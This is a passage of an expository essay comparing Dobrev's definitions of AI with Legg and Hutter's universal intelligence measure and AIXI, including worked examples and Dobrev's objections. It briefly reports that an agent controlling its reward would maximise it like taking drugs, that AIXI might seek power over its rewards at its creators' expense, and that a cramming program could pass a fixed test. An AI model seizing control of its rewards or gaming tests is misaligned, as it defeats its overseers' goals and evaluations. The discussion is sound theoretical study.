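An examiner can't run a program in all 10^230 worlds but can estimate its average success from a random sample. The examiner draws N machines, lets the program play 100 games in each, and averages the results. The precision depends on N and hardly at all on the total number of worlds, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. Since each result lies between 0 and 1, the standard error for 1,000 worlds is at most 0.016. A program that averaged 0.75 in such a sample would be at least three standard errors above the threshold.

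Dobrev saw from the beginning that a programmer who has a fixed list of test worlds can write a program for exactly those worlds, like a student who memorizes the answers to all the exam questions. Dobrev calls this the cramming program. It would pass the test but fail in any other world. Sanghi and Dowe's program for IQ tests had a similar weakness.

Dobrev's first remedy was to use many varied worlds and accept only the shortest program that passes. A cramming program must contain something about each world, so it grows as worlds are added, while a program that learns stays the same length. The cramming program may be shorter when there are few worlds, but it must be longer once there are enough. In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2018) suggests the more practical remedy of testing a candidate suspected of cramming on a thousand new worlds, but adds that there were no candidate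 programs to test.

Requiring the program to be short doesn't exclude TD5, which is short but takes practically forever to run. The 2005 definition sets no limit on computing time. Dobrev later assumed that one would have to look for a program that was both short and efficient, since cramming programs are efficient but long.

### TD6 and the search for a model

TD6 is closer to what Dobrev had in mind, because it builds a model of its world and plans with it. It goes through all deterministic Turing machines, starting with the shortest, and adopts the first one that would have produced its whole life so far. It then uses this machine to look several moves ahead, as a chess program does. It doesn't need to average over possible responses, because the model predicts only one for each action.

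The search is practical only for very simple worlds. According to Dobrev, it becomes unmanageable once the machine has more than about five states. If the world involves chance, the model must also reproduce every random event so far, and it soon becomes too complex to find. Dobrev's 1993 program, *First and oldest application*, had already used the search to predict number sequences. The idea came from an experiment in which hens learned to skip every second grain in a row after a biologist made those grains taste bad.

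In *AI*, the sequel to the first magazine article, Dobrev (2001) points out that a model that has been right a million times may still be wrong the next time. The 2009 lecture describes a program that reduces this risk by combining a fixed number of models. Each model's weight is the product of the probabilities it assigned to what actually happened, and the program chooses the action with the highest weighted average. This is Solomonoff's way of combining predictions, limited to a finite list of models and extended to actions. As Dobrev says, the program still requires too much computation to be useful in practice.

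Dobrev thought that the real fault of TD6 was that it searched for the model as a single piece, which the agent has to replace entirely after one failed prediction. A model made of many small parts could change a little at a time. In the tic-tac-toe world, one part with three states keeps track of the eye's column, and the agent can find it because "left" always fails in the first state and never in the other two. A second part keeps track of the eye's row in the same way. A single part describing the whole board would need up to 3^9 = 19,683 states, one for every way of filling the nine cells, so Dobrev uses nine small parts instead, one for each cell.

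## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Dobrev's 2005 definition divides programs into those that average more than 0.7 and those that don't. Hutter wanted a ranking instead. His 2000 paper on AIXI describes intelligence as a matter of degree, with a smooth transition from crystals through viruses, plants and apes to humans. On this view, the best we can hope for is to order all systems by intelligence. If the ordering has a highest element, it is the most intelligent system that could exist.

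### From an ordering to a number

Hutter's "intelligence order relation" compares agents by their expected reward in an unknown world. The expectation covers every program that could be the world, each weighted by 2^−length. Agent A ranks at least as high as agent B if A's expected future reward is at least as great as B's at every step and after every possible history. The relation reappears as Definition 5.14 in Hutter's 2005 book.

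This condition is hard to satisfy because it must hold for "every possible history." Suppose A always avoids a certain trap and earns more than B throughout its life, but would escape the trap more slowly than B if someone put it there. Then neither agent ranks above the other. Universal intelligence, Υ, compares agents only at the start of their lives, by the total reward they can expect. Each agent gets a single number, so any two agents are comparable, and A's behavior in the trap no longer matters.

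Legg and Hutter derived Υ from this relation but justify it differently. They begin with ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances, David Wechsler of dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg of achieving whatever one wants in life. In all ten, Legg and Hutter find an individual that deals with something outside itself, tries to achieve something there, and can't know everything about it in advance. Their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines these elements.

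Legg and Hutter chose these ten definitions for their similar perspective, so the list shows that the view is well established but not that experts agree on it. They discuss other definitions separately, such as Lewis Terman's, that intelligence is the ability to think abstractly. In their opinion, this only replaces one undefined term with another.

The formula follows the informal definition closely:

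Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The value V(π, μ) stands for the ability to achieve goals, and the sum over all worlds μ stands for the wide range of environments. The weight 2^−K(μ) comes from Occam's razor and has no counterpart in the informal definition, so it needs a separate justification.

### Rewards and computable worlds

An agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. Legg and Hutter therefore require a goal, which the agent must have some way of learning. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to one task, and explaining the goal in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, including dogs and cats. Legg and Hutter use a reward signal, which avoids both problems. As in research on animals, however, a low score doesn't show whether the agent was unable to do the task or never found out what the task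 was.

The environments are all worlds whose probabilities a program can compute. Allowing every probability distribution would add uncountably many worlds that have no finite description. No computer could run these worlds as tests, and most of them contain little structure that an agent could learn.

### A cap in place of discounting

If a life has no end, the definition needs a rule about late rewards. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrates this with an agent that is rewarded only during holidays and earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row. In a life of 110 days, the best plan is to work for the first 10 days and rest for the other 100. In a life of 10,100 days, it is to work for the first 100 days and rest for the other 10,000. The longer the life, the longer the agent should work before its holiday. An immortal agent that reasons this way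 works forever and never receives any reward.

The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward's value by a fixed number γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth 0.42 at ten steps away and about 0.004 at 100. An agent with this discount plans about 20 steps ahead, or 1/(1 − γ) in general. Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting because, for any fixed γ, some task requires planning further ahead. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

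Legg and Hutter also consider dividing the reward at step i by i². The agent then looks ahead about as many steps as it has already taken. They find this appealing because people of age k seem to plan for perhaps the next k years.

Legg and Hutter finally chose to cap the total reward at 1 instead of using either discount, so the definition no longer needs γ. (Dobrev later attacked the cap.) Any world with rewards from 0 to 1 can be made to fit the cap by multiplying the reward at step i by 2^−i, or by a number that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/(i(i+1)), because both series add up to 1. Discounting is therefore part of the worlds instead of the formula, and every computable schedule of rewards occurs among the worlds with some weight.

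The cap keeps every value finite, but it doesn't ensure that a world has a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a world with only one reward. If the agent first takes a certain action at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, so the total never exceeds 1. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so for every policy there is a better one.

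### Complexity rather than difficulty

Hernández-Orallo objects to Legg and Hutter's weights because a complex world can have a trivial solution. Legg and Hutter knew this but chose to weight worlds by complexity rather than by difficulty.

Their reason is that an agent applying Occam's razor compares hypotheses about the whole world, including the parts that don't affect its reward. The test favors agents that prefer simple hypotheses only if such hypotheses are true more often in the test, and weights based on difficulty wouldn't ensure that. Hernández-Orallo wants a high score to mean that the agent can find complex solutions, while Legg and Hutter want it to mean that the agent draws sensible conclusions from limited evidence.

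Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which reasoning sensibly gets a player shot. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. By the 13th note, any intelligent player will have settled on yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

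The weights lead to the same conclusion. The version with the gun needs a longer program than the version without it. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the harmless version has about a million times the weight, so the player who says yes scores higher on average.

### A ladder of agents

Nobody can compute Υ for an agent of any interest, but one can sometimes argue that one agent has more of it than another. Legg and Hutter do this for a series of agents:

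| Agent | How it chooses its actions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All actions are equally likely | Every regularity |
| Deep Blue | It plays chess | Everything except chess |
| Basic | It records the average reward after each pair of observation and action, then takes the best action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise | Patterns that depend on earlier steps |
| 2back | As Basic, but its records cover the last two steps | Rewards that require a sacrifice first |
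| 2forward | As 2back, but it maximizes the sum of the next two rewards | Longer plans |
| AIXI | It maximizes expected total reward over all computable worlds | Whatever no single policy could gain on average |

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below Basic because chess is only one world in the sum. If the shortest program for chess had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about 10^−301 to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

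The alternating world described earlier separates Basic from 2back. In step k, the reward for having changed direction is 2^−k. The first possible reward comes in step 3, so perfect alternation earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4. A random agent earns half of that on average.

Basic has one record for "up" and one for "down", and neither can express the rule. If it comes to prefer one action, it takes that action in 95 percent of steps (90 percent by preference and half of the random 10 percent). It then changes direction in only 9.5 percent of steps and does worse than the random agent. Legg and Hutter write that Basic beats the random agent in almost all worlds, so this very simple world must be one of the exceptions. 2back also records its previous action and can learn that changing direction is rewarded.

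The agent has little time to learn. After step 10, only 1/256 of the possible reward is still to come. If the rewards shrank like 1/(k(k+1)) instead, 27 percent would remain, and learning would matter much more.

This also weakens Legg and Hutter's argument that 2back outranks Basic, which is plausible but which they have not proved. They point out that 2back can adapt to every regularity Basic can, which is true if 2back has enough time. But with four actions and ten observations, Basic has 40 pairs to learn about, while 2back has 1,600 sequences of two pairs, even without counting rewards. 2back may therefore lag behind Basic in worlds where rewards come early.

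The slide world shows why an agent has to plan. At the bottom of a playground slide the agent can rest, which brings a reward of 2^(−k−4) in step k, or climb, which brings nothing. From the top it always slides down, whatever it does, and receives 2^−k. If the first reward that depends on an action comes in step 2, two simple strategies earn the following:

| Step | Always rest | Climb whenever possible |
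|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/64 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/128 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/512 | 1/32 |
| Total over all steps | 1/32 | 1/6 |

Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. Basic and 2back look only at the next reward, so they choose to rest, and they climb only when a random action makes them. 2forward compares resting twice with climbing and then sliding, so it chooses to climb once it has learned these rewards.

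If the ladder took two steps to climb, 2forward would stay at the bottom too. One could then define an agent that looks three steps ahead, and so on. But Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher Υ. They also don't know where people would rank by Υ. People should do well in very simple worlds, but much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning programs might score as well as people.

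### How AIXI chooses, and why nobody can run it

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, applied to interactive worlds instead of sequences. It gives each computable world ν the initial weight 2^−K(ν), and at each step it multiplies this weight by the probability, under ν, of the observation and reward it received.

The weighted average of all these worlds behaves like a single world, called the mixture and written ξ. AIXI follows the policy π that maximizes V(π, ξ). It finds its next action by working backwards, as in Dobrev's Max-Sum algorithm, using the probabilities from ξ.

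Suppose there are only two possible worlds, A with weight 1/4 and B with weight 1/8, so A is twice as likely. The agent has ten steps and two buttons. The blue button pays 0.05 in both worlds. The red button always pays 0.1 in B and nothing in A. An agent that maximized only the next reward would press blue, since red pays 0.033 on average.

AIXI compares whole plans. Pressing blue ten times earns 0.5. If AIXI tries red first, it learns which world it is in. In B it keeps pressing red and earns 1.0. In A it switches to blue and earns 0.45 in the remaining nine steps. The average for this plan is 1/3 × 1.0 + 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.633, which is more than 0.5, so AIXI tries red first. Dobrev's TD4 had to set aside a share of its games for experiments, whereas AIXI experiments when doing so raises its expected total reward.

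The same example shows why AIXI has the highest Υ. With the original weights, the plan that tries red contributes 1/4 × 0.45 + 1/8 × 1.0 = 0.2375 to Υ, and the plan that always presses blue contributes 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875. These are the two averages above multiplied by 3/8, the total weight of the two worlds. In general, the value of a policy in a weighted average of worlds is the weighted average of its values in them:

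V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

A policy that maximizes the left side therefore maximizes the right side too. For the same reason, Dobrev's TD5 has the highest average over a finite set of worlds.

The argument assumes that some policy attains the maximum. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for discounted rewards. The world that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t shows that the cap alone doesn't guarantee it. If no policy attains the maximum, agents could come arbitrarily close to the least upper bound of Υ without reaching it.

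An agent with the highest Υ still isn't the best in every world. In Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, one of two possible first actions leads to reward at every later step, and the other leads to no reward ever again. A second world swaps the results of the two actions. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so no agent can do well in both worlds. Dobrev's first definition excluded worlds that allow such fatal errors, but Υ includes them.

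In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many actions is correct, and trying a wrong one reveals only that it is wrong. With a million actions, about 20 bits are enough to identify the correct one, but finding it may take almost a million attempts. A Solomonoff predictor, by contrast, makes at most 20 mistakes on a letter series from a 20-bit program, because it receives the right letter after each mistake.

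Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in at least one. Such an agent would have a higher Υ than AIXI, because every world has a positive weight.

No computer can run AIXI, because the weights depend on K, which no program can compute. Even if K were available, the planning would take far too long. With four actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward, there are 40^20, or about 10^32, histories of 20 steps.

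Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each one t steps per action. It follows the program with the highest estimate of its own future reward, and it accepts only programs with a proof that they don't overestimate. Under a modified form of the order relation, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within these limits. But it needs about t × 2^l steps for every action, which for l = 1,000 is about 10^301 times as many as one of its programs takes.

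Legg and Hutter defend using an uncomputable quantity by comparing intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant pattern of any kind, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If randomness meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Dobrev's cramming program exploits a fixed list of worlds in the same way. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as strongly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

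### Objections and replies

Legg and Hutter report that the most common criticism of their posters and talks was that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong, and the next most common was that it was obviously right and already well known. One of them once chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation, but didn't get one.

The philosopher Ned Block objected to the Turing test with the example of a machine that passes it by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Such a machine seems to have no intelligence, although it behaves as if it did. The objection also applies to Υ. Most of the total weight lies in a finite number of worlds, and in each of these nearly all the reward comes within a finite number of steps. A large enough table could therefore come very close to the highest possible Υ, although filling it in would amount to doing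 AIXI's planning in advance.

Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. A machine that succeeds in a huge range of worlds has the ability they want to measure, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an extremely large table. David Dowe has proposed excluding such tables from the Turing test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject. Dobrev's early rule, which accepted only the shortest program that passed, had a similar purpose.

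The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance, and if it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, Υ already takes it into account. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and creativity. This won't persuade anyone who believes that intelligence requires understanding, because they can answer that Υ measures something else. But Legg and Hutter aim to build powerful and flexible machines, and performance is what matters for that purpose.

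Several definitions of intelligence mention limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that needs a thousand years for each action can have a high score. Legg and Hutter consider a resource limit in the definition either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If someone discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used more computation. They also argue that no one would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

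Legg and Hutter regard intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity and an important goal for research. Υ gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data, because slow learners lose reward, but not to agents that think faster, because the world does not change until the agent acts. Measuring speed of thought would require worlds that keep changing while the agent thinks.

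Some critics doubt that the physical universe is computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no law of standard physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but they can't compute anything an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time. If physicists found an uncomputable process, one could redefine Υ using a stronger model of computation. Even without that change, an agent with a high Υ would probably still do well, because computable approximations of physics have been very accurate.

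The reward signal is harder to find in nature, where rewards don't come from outside. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside the person who touches it. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. This system would have to be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to taking drugs.

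Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. One of their reasons is that AIXI might seek power over its rewards at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose.

### Agents inside their worlds

In Legg and Hutter's loop, the agent is separate from the world and affects it only through actions. Real agents are part of the world, and other agents in it may try to predict them. AIXI can't fully represent this situation. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains an exact copy of AIXI.

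Adding the missing agent to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain this with two agents that are uncertain about each other's policies. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's hypotheses, adding it changes the second agent's predictions. That may change the second agent's best policy, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses.

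They solve this by replacing worlds with "universes" that include the agent itself. The agent then predicts its own actions along with its observations. They prove that some predictor can reason consistently about universes containing other agents that use the same predictor.

An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that regards the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gets it more whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates. Cooperating is better on average if the agent thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Philosophers disagree about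 whether it is rational to count one's own choice as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for agents that are part of their world.

No world in the sum for Υ lets every agent meet its own copy. A world that contains a copy of program P contains that copy whichever agent is being tested, so only P meets its own copy there.

### Worlds that may end

Wyeth and Hutter examine another gap in the set-up, which is that a program representing a world may stop producing observations. No algorithm can remove all such programs from a list, so AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that may break off, and the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

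In their "perilous" world, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 percent chance that the world ends before giving the reward. With a discount that halves the value of rewards at each step, always taking the safe action has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. This is better than always taking the risky action, which has a value of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3.

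Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance instead. The hypothesis has stopped making predictions, but the agent's life may continue. A cautious agent could then assume the worst possible rewards from that point. In the perilous world the lowest reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy now has a value of 4/3, which reverses the ranking.

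The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, as it can be in Legg and Hutter's definition, because the worst continuation then gives as little reward as death. They differ if rewards can be negative, because death then ends the losses. Earlier work cited by Wyeth and Hutter found that agents with only negative rewards behave suicidally.

### The upper end of a scale

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Legg and Hutter are among its fourteen authors. *From AGI to ASI* uses Υ, which it calls the Legg-Hutter score, to describe a continuous scale of machine intelligence with three named points. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms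 large groups of human experts in virtually every field. AIXI, the third point, is the upper end of the scale.

They set a high bar for ASI. For example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, perhaps in a tenth of the time.

Nobody has calculated a Legg-Hutter score for any of these systems, and Genewein and colleagues say their use of it is "not literal". They use the scale to show that intelligence can extend well beyond the human level and that a theoretical limit exists. It doesn't show how far below the limit people or current AI models are. The descriptions of AGI and ASI refer to tasks that matter to people, while Υ covers all computable tasks, so a system could improve greatly by one measure without a similar change in the other.

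Genewein and colleagues also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm. To compare it with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialized system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set grows to include more and more kinds of task.

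They think the theory gives some support to current methods. Training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction, and developers could add planning to it, as AIXI does. But they call these arguments incomplete. Simple approximations of AIXI need rapidly increasing computing power for each further gain, and the theory has not driven most modern progress.

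They also acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in this one. One could limit the average to tasks of present or future human interest, but this would invalidate many proofs about AIXI. A milder remedy is to keep all the worlds but choose a reference machine that gives the relevant ones shorter programs and therefore more weight.

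## Dobrev's objections to Legg and Hutter, and his later definitions

In March 2013 Dobrev listed six "striking mistakes" in Legg and Hutter's 2006 report. He took their measure Υ to be an attempt to free his 2005 definition of its main parameters: the length of life, the size of the machines and the threshold of 0.7. He thought the attempt failed because they had replaced the fixed length of life with a discount, and the fixed size with a factor of 1/2 for each unit of complexity. In his view, they had avoided the threshold only by not saying how much intelligence makes a program AI.

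Part of Dobrev's criticism rests on a misreading. He thought the 2006 report offered two definitions, one with geometric discounting and one with capped rewards, but Legg and Hutter discuss discounting there only to explain why they prefer the cap. They do leave out a threshold for counting as intelligent, but a scale of intelligence doesn't need one.

### Whether Υ is infinite

Dobrev argues that Υ is infinite for every program, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. His claim would be true if any string of bits could be a program.

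But the objection fails, because the 2006 report measures complexity on a "prefix universal Turing machine", which accepts only prefix-free programs, so the weights add up to at most 1. An agent's value in any world is also at most 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

In the report, Legg and Hutter loosely define the collection of worlds as "the space of all programs" that compute suitable worlds. Taken literally, this would count a world once for every program that computes it. A world whose shortest program has 10 bits also has infinitely many longer programs, and each would add another 2^−10 times the agent's value, so the sum would be infinite after all. In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter sum over the worlds themselves, so each world counts once.

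### How complex the average world is

Dobrev also proposed repairing the supposed mistake by first averaging the agent's scores over all worlds of complexity n and then giving that average the weight 2^−n. The average complexity is then 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + ... = 2, whereas Dobrev had chosen machines of size 20. Machines with 20 or more states would together get only about two millionths of the weight. Raising the average to 20 would require replacing the factor 1/2 with 0.95, so the factor is also a parameter.

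The arithmetic is right, but it applies to Dobrev's repaired formula, not to Υ. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of the program, not for each state of a Turing machine. With five symbols, the table of a two-state machine takes about 43 bits to write down, and that of a 20-state machine takes about 764.

With prefix-free programs, the average complexity is infinite. In some worlds, the agent has to predict a fixed string of k bits. A program for such a world can consist of k followed by the bits. Encoding k so that its end is recognizable takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so each of these worlds has a weight of roughly 2^−k / k², apart from a constant factor. There are 2^k such worlds, so their total weight is about 1/k². Most of them have no description much shorter than k bits, so together they add about k × 1/k² = 1/k to the average complexity. Adding these contributions for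 every k gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

The average size can be infinite even if most of the weight lies on simple worlds, just as a lottery with rare but enormous prizes can have an infinite average prize although most tickets win little. Dobrev's worry that trivial worlds dominate the score may therefore still be justified, depending on the reference machine. Dobrev addresses the infinite average in the 2013 paper, pointing out that one can still find a size beyond which all machines together hardly affect the result.

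Dobrev also doesn't think that complex worlds should count for more, and later criticized the C-test for giving harder questions more weight, because an agent that fails a simple task has a serious problem, whereas it may solve a hard one by a lucky guess. Dobrev therefore agrees with Legg and Hutter that simple worlds should count for more, but disagrees with them about how much more.

### Whether capped rewards leave room for learning

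Dobrev considers the cap on total reward the definition's worst fault. Rewards are never negative, so the total can't fall, and the only possible mistake is to miss a reward. A missed reward can't be recovered, which makes every mistake fatal. Programs can't learn from fatal mistakes, so success in any one world depends on luck. Luck evens out over many worlds, so all programs turn out equally intelligent. Dobrev compares the cap to a belief among a mathematics professor's students that he had a limited supply of A grades, so that the last to be examined would not get one however much they knew.

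Under a cap on total reward, an agent can make mistakes and still earn the maximum. Suppose a world gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct answer, up to ten times. An agent that gives a thousand wrong answers first can still earn the full 1. The professor's last students suffer because earlier students took the grades, but an agent doesn't compete with others for its rewards.

In other worlds a missed reward is lost, but learning still increases the total. In the alternating world, where the first possible reward is 1/8 in step 3 and each later one is half as large, perfect play earns 1/4 and random play earns 1/8 on average. Consider a learner that acts at random at first, then discovers the rule and receives every reward from step 6 on. On average it earns half of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32, or 7/64, from the first three rewards, and then 1/64 + 1/128 + ... = 1/32 from the rest. Its expected total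 is 9/64, or about 0.141.

The learner therefore beats random play, which is enough to refute the claim that all programs score the same. But it obtains only an eighth of the possible improvement, because most of the reward has gone by the time it understands the world. With rewards of 1/(k(k+1)) it would obtain half:

| | Reward 2^−k in step k | Reward 1/(k(k+1)) in step k |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alternation | 0.250 | 0.333 |
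| Learner with every reward from step 6 | 0.141 | 0.250 |
| Random play | 0.125 | 0.167 |

How much learning matters for Υ thus depends on the weight of worlds whose rewards shrink slowly, and Legg and Hutter don't estimate that weight.

The objection also applies to Dobrev's own definition. Suppose a world gives a reward of 0.01 for a victory, 0.005 for a draw and nothing for a loss, and life lasts 100 games. The total reward then equals Dobrev's Success. It never falls or exceeds 1, and every avoidable loss lowers the highest total the agent can still reach, which is one of Dobrev's criteria for a fatal error.

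Dobrev suggests scoring the average reward instead of the sum. In a life of fixed length, this only divides every score by the same number. In an endless life the change matters, but an agent that learns to alternate after a million steps then has the same long-run average as one that learns after five. In 2005, Dobrev had limited the length of a life to exclude such slow learners. By the time of the 2019 definition, Dobrev had also decided that fatal errors "are not really a problem", because a test consists of many lives and an accident in a few of them hardly changes the average.

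Dobrev's sixth objection is about the source of rewards. Legg and Hutter describe a separate goal system, which would make the cap on rewards a rule of that system rather than a law of nature. Dobrev replies that people have no built-in rewards. Their evolutionary score depends on survival and reproduction, and they never learn it. Pain and pleasure are only instincts and can mislead. Having a bad tooth pulled, for example, hurts but is good for the patient. If Dobrev is right, human life doesn't fit his own set-up either, because the agent there sees every victory and loss.

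### Policies and memory

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, a policy chooses actions from the history alone. Dobrev objects that such an agent has no memory. If it decided to get a beer from the fridge, ten seconds later it would notice that it was walking to the fridge but not know whether it wanted beer or milk. If someone had asked it for a beer, it could find the request in its history, but the history contains no record of a decision it made itself.

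This is not a problem if the decision followed from earlier events by a fixed rule. A program with memory starts in a certain state, and at each step its rule determines the next action and the next state from the current state and the latest observation and reward. Anyone who knows the rule and the history can therefore rerun the program from the start and recover every state it has been in, including the one that records "beer". The instruction "replay the program on this history and do what it does next" is a policy, and it leads to the same actions as the program in every world.

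If the program makes random choices, replaying it isn't enough, because the choices could come out differently the second time. Suppose the program secretly tosses a coin. After heads it picks up a bottle opener and then a beer, and after tails a glass and then the milk. A policy can pick up the opener or the glass with probability 1/2 each. The history then shows which one the agent picked up, so the policy can choose the matching drink with certainty. In general, the policy gives each action the probability that the program would take it, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives every possible history the same probability as under the program.

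Dobrev is right that a real agent would keep a summary of its past, such as a count of heads, rather than go through its whole life again before each action. But Υ scores an agent only on what it does, and a program that keeps a summary has a policy like any other. The objection would be sound against a policy that could use only the latest observation. Dobrev makes that criticism in a 2022 doctoral thesis, which calls the idea of AI as a "memoryless function" a common misconception.

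Dobrev later adopted the same description. In the 2019 definition, AI is a strategy, which gives the next move for every possible beginning of a life. Dobrev's reservation about strategies is now that they remember everything, while a real agent may forget. This is the opposite of the earlier reservation.

Dobrev also accuses Legg and Hutter of denying that the world has an inner structure, because they describe it only by its responses. But a program that computes a world's responses may have any number of hidden states, and an agent may try to work out what they are.

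### Computable worlds

Legg and Hutter include only computable worlds. Dobrev says they derive this restriction from Church's thesis, the thesis that a computer can carry out any calculation that follows a definite method. In 2000 Dobrev used it to argue that AI must be a program, but the thesis doesn't imply that the world is a program, and no experiment could determine whether it is.

Legg and Hutter write only that an uncomputable physical system, if anyone found one, would overturn the thesis. They don't quite claim to have proved it, so computability remains an assumption, as Dobrev says.

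The assumption that worlds are computable matters less than it seems, because a program can reproduce any finite record of a world, if necessary by containing the whole record. Dobrev uses this argument in the 2019 paper to defend the choice of computable worlds, reasoning that every world with a time limit is computable, so the restriction excludes nothing and only gives simple worlds more weight. In Legg and Hutter's definition, where lives are endless, the argument covers any finite number of steps. However, a world that needs a long program gets very little weight. For example, a row of a million irregular bits needs a program of about a million bits, so its weight is around 2^−1,000,000.

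Dobrev's 2013 paper also describes an agent that must predict an uncomputable row of zeros and ones. No program can predict every bit, but an agent might notice that zeros are more common than ones, or that a one often follows a zero. This supports Legg and Hutter's view that an agent that does well in computable worlds would probably cope with an uncomputable one.

### Who came first

In the same paper, Dobrev complains that Legg and Hutter "failed to quote the Bulgarian primary source". They didn't cite Dobrev's work. It is absent from the 2006 report's reference list and from the 2007 paper's survey of formal definitions and tests.

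The dates, however, don't support the claim that Dobrev's work was Legg and Hutter's source. Hutter's paper on AIXI dates from April 2000, seven months before Dobrev's first magazine article. Dobrev's formal definition followed in 2005, the same year as Legg and Hutter's first poster on Υ. Legg and Hutter say that Υ derives from Hutter's ordering of agents. The C-test, from 1998, predates both Hutter's paper and Dobrev's article.

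Dobrev had not cited any of this earlier work either. The bibliography of Dobrev's 2005 paper consists of seven works by Dobrev, one paper by Kolmogorov and Uspensky, and one by Turing.

Dobrev later corrected both omissions. In the 2019 paper, Dobrev apologized for not having cited the 1998 work and recognized it as the first formal definition of AI. In *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, Dobrev (2022) apologized to Hutter and Legg for an "unfair allegation", having read Hutter's 2000 paper carefully and found that Hutter had presented the main concepts "well before I did". Dobrev (2025) repeated the apology in the journal version.

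### A thousand worlds and a thousand games

Dobrev's later definitions began as corrections to his 2005 one. Under the 2005 definition, the examiner interrupted a machine that ran for too long and restarted it without resetting its tape. In *Giving the AI definition a form suitable for the engineer* (2013), Dobrev noted that this might leave the tape in a state where every further move leads to another deadlock. He fixed this by allowing incorrect moves.

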